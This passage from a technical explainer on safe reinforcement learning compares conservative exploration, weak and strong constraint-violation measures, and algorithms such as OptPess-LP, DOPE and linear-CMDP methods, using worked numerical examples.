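where π_b is the baseline, π₁ to π_k are the policies used so far, and α is the fraction of the baseline's return that the operator is willing to lose.

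If the baseline's return is 10 and α is 0.1, the required average is 9. Nine episodes with the baseline give a total of 90, which is enough for ten episodes, so the agent may use a policy with an expected return of zero in the tenth. Each episode with the baseline increases the amount of return the agent can give up later to explore.

To check the condition, the agent must estimate a new policy's return before using it. Daoudi and colleagues do this with off-policy evaluation, which estimates one policy's return from data that other policies collected. If the new policy would produce a stored episode twice as often as the earlier policies did, that episode counts double. The algorithm proposes the policy with the highest optimistic estimate, then checks the condition using pessimistic estimates. If the condition fails, it uses the baseline instead.

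They prove that, with high probability, the condition holds after every episode, and that the reward lost by playing the baseline grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The proof requires the policies to overlap enough for stored episodes to be informative. This overlap shrinks quickly as episodes get longer. If a new policy is 10 per cent more likely to choose each stored action than the policy that collected it, a 100-step episode gets a weight of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. The algorithm caps such weights, which makes the estimate more stable but introduces bias. Two policies like TD3's, which output a single action for each state, may not overlap at all.

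The guarantee also does not limit cost. In the warehouse example, conservative exploration protects people near the cart only if the reward already accounts for their safety. The detour has a return of 7.29 and no cost, while the short aisle has a return of 9 and a cost of 1. If the detour is the baseline, the short aisle always satisfies the conservative condition, even though its cost is four times the limit of 0.25.

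### How violations cancel out

Theorems about learning under a cost limit usually measure two totals over K episodes. Regret is the reward lost by not using the best permitted policy π* from the start:

regret = sum over k of [J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)].

The second total is the cumulative violation, which has a weak and a strong form:

weak violation = sum over k of [J_c(π_k) − d]

strong violation = sum over k of max(0, J_c(π_k) − d).

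In the weak form, an episode below the limit makes up for one above it. The table compares three learners with a limit of 25.

| Expected cost per episode | Weak violation after 1,000 episodes | Strong violation after 1,000 | Strong violation after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternates between 40 and 10 | 0 | 7,500 | 75,000 |
| 40 for 100 episodes, then 25 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

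The learner that is unsafe in every second episode looks as good under the weak measure as the one that is always within the limit, but it is the worst of the three under the strong measure. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with the example of a car, where driving too cautiously in the next episode does not undo a crash into a wall.

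In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) proved bounds for both kinds of violation in CMDPs with finitely many states and actions and unknown transition probabilities. When the agent plans with a linear program, the bounds on regret and strong violation grow in proportion to √K, ignoring logarithms and the size of the problem, so the bound on average violation per episode falls as 1/√K. For primal-dual methods, which include SAC-Lag, they could bound only weak violation, because the cost can oscillate around its limit forever while its average converges.

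Müller and colleagues gave the first sublinear bound on strong violation for an efficient primal-dual method. They dampen the oscillation by adding an entropy bonus and shrinking λ slightly at every update, so that old violations gradually lose their influence on λ. In a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the ordinary method kept exceeding the limit, while theirs settled down. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate affected the frequency of the cost oscillations but not their size.

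Their bound is proportional to K^0.93, so ten times as many episodes reduce the bound on average violation by only 15 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for a √K bound. They found the settings from the proof too pessimistic and chose others by experiment. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later improved both bounds to √K with another primal-dual method.

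### Moving away from a known safe policy

To avoid all violations, the agent needs a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by a known amount. OptPess-LP, from *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, follows this policy until it has enough data to try others. It adds a margin to the estimated cost of each action in each state, and the margin shrinks as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action there.

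Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the safe policy has a cost of 5 per episode. After 100 episodes, the agent estimates this cost correctly but with a margin of 40, so its pessimistic estimate is 45. The margin falls to 20 after 400 episodes and 10 after 1,600. OptPess-LP leaves the safe policy once the pessimistic estimate is below 15, the midpoint between 5 and 25, which here takes about 1,600 episodes.

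An unfamiliar route might still have a pessimistic cost estimate of 105. The agent can take it in a tenth of episodes and follow the safe policy, which has a cost of 15, in the rest. Even if the route's true cost is that high, the expected cost is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 105 = 24, which is within the limit. The gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit allows this exploration, and a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions encourages it. As the agent gathers data, the margins in its cost estimates shrink and it can take the route more often.

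Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) found that OptPess-LP stays with the safe policy for too long in practice. Their method, DOPE, also plans with the most favourable transition probabilities that fit the data, which encourages exploration, while the margins on cost keep it safe. In simulations with 20 runs each, neither method violated the constraints, and DOPE lost less reward. In one task, a device streaming media could use a fast connection for at most five steps out of ten on average. An optimistic method without cost margins violated that limit significantly.

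With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a safe policy of cost d₀, DOPE's regret is at most proportional to

S × H³ × √(A × K) / (d − d₀),

ignoring logarithms. OptPess-LP's bound is larger by a factor of √S. The table compares how the totals grow with K.

| Method | What the agent knows beforehand | Regret | Violation | Can violations cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, linear program | a permitted policy exists | √K | √K | no |
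| Efroni and colleagues, primal-dual | a strictly safe policy exists | √K | √K | yes |
| Müller and colleagues | a strictly safe policy exists | K^0.93 | K^0.93 | no |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | a strictly safe policy exists, and its cost | √K | constant | yes |
| OptPess-LP and DOPE | a strictly safe policy and its cost | √K | zero | no |

OptPess-PrimalDual, from the same paper as OptPess-LP, starts with a tighter limit and gradually relaxes it. Its total violation stays below a constant however long it trains, but only in the weak sense, where cautious later episodes help to offset violations in the first ones.

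"Zero violation" in these theorems means that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses has an expected cost within the limit. With a limit of 0.25, for example, the warehouse cart could endanger someone on a quarter of its trips and still have zero violation. If the limit is zero, no policy can be strictly safe, so the theorems do not apply.

A very low limit also makes learning slow. DOPE runs the safe policy for a number of episodes proportional to S²AH⁴ / (d − d₀)². Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 4,000 episodes for a three-state test problem and 550,000 for the streaming task. Li and colleagues' driving tests used a limit of 0.01, so the gap d − d₀ could be at most 0.01. DOPE would then need at least 10,000 times as many episodes with the safe policy as it would with a gap of 1.

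### From counting visits to neural networks

The margins in OptPess-LP and DOPE depend on how often the agent has tried each action in each state. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never encounters exactly the same state twice, so its counts would stay at zero or one and the margins would never shrink. Dividing the readings into coarse cells does not help much, because with 1,000 cells, four actions, 1,000 steps per episode and a gap of 20, DOPE's formula still gives 10¹⁶ episodes with the safe policy.

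*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) removed the dependence on the number of states for linear CMDPs, in which value functions are weighted sums of known features. Data from one state improves the estimates for others with similar features. The agent returns to the safe policy only when its estimate of that policy's cost is uncertain, and the number of such episodes grows logarithmically with K. With high probability, every policy it uses has an expected cost within the limit.

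The regret bound is proportional to √(d_f⁵H⁸K) / ξ, where d_f is the number of features, H is the number of steps per episode, K is the number of episodes, and ξ is the gap between the safe policy and the limit. With ten features, ten steps per episode and a gap of 1, the bound falls below the largest possible loss only after about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The safety guarantee holds from the first episode, but the theorem gives little indication of how soon the agent becomes useful.

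Because a neural network's learned features change during training, the uncertainty formula for linear models no longer gives a proven upper bound on cost. Deep methods use substitutes such as CAL's disagreement between critics, which misses any error the critics share. The theorems also assume that the agent can solve its planning problem accurately, but an actor network improves in small steps and may settle on a poor policy.

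*Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) bounds regret and violation when the limit is uncertain. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) counts violations at each step instead of over an episode. Its method works backwards from the end of the episode and treats a state as safe only if the agent has a safe action there, which rules out states where failure is unavoidable. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies how much data an agent needs to find a nearly optimal policy with zero violation, but the zero-violation guarantee covers only the final policy, not the ones the agent uses while learning.

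Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, prove something about the policy updates themselves. Their critic estimates a risk F between 0 and 1:

F(s) = u(s) + γ(1 − u(s)) × expected F(s′),

where u is 0 in a safe state and approaches 1 as violations become more severe. When the direction that raises reward conflicts with the one that lowers risk, the method removes the conflicting part of each, much as COX-Q does for exploration. With small enough steps, every such update then raises reward and lowers risk, and the policy reaches a low-risk region within a bounded number of updates.

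In a simulated emergency-braking task, the trained policy was safe from every state tested and performed on average 1.05 per cent below the optimum. However, the proof requires exact gradients, which a neural critic can only estimate from data. The proof also allows the agent to start with an unsafe policy, so the policy can still be unsafe after the first few updates, even if each one lowers its risk a little.
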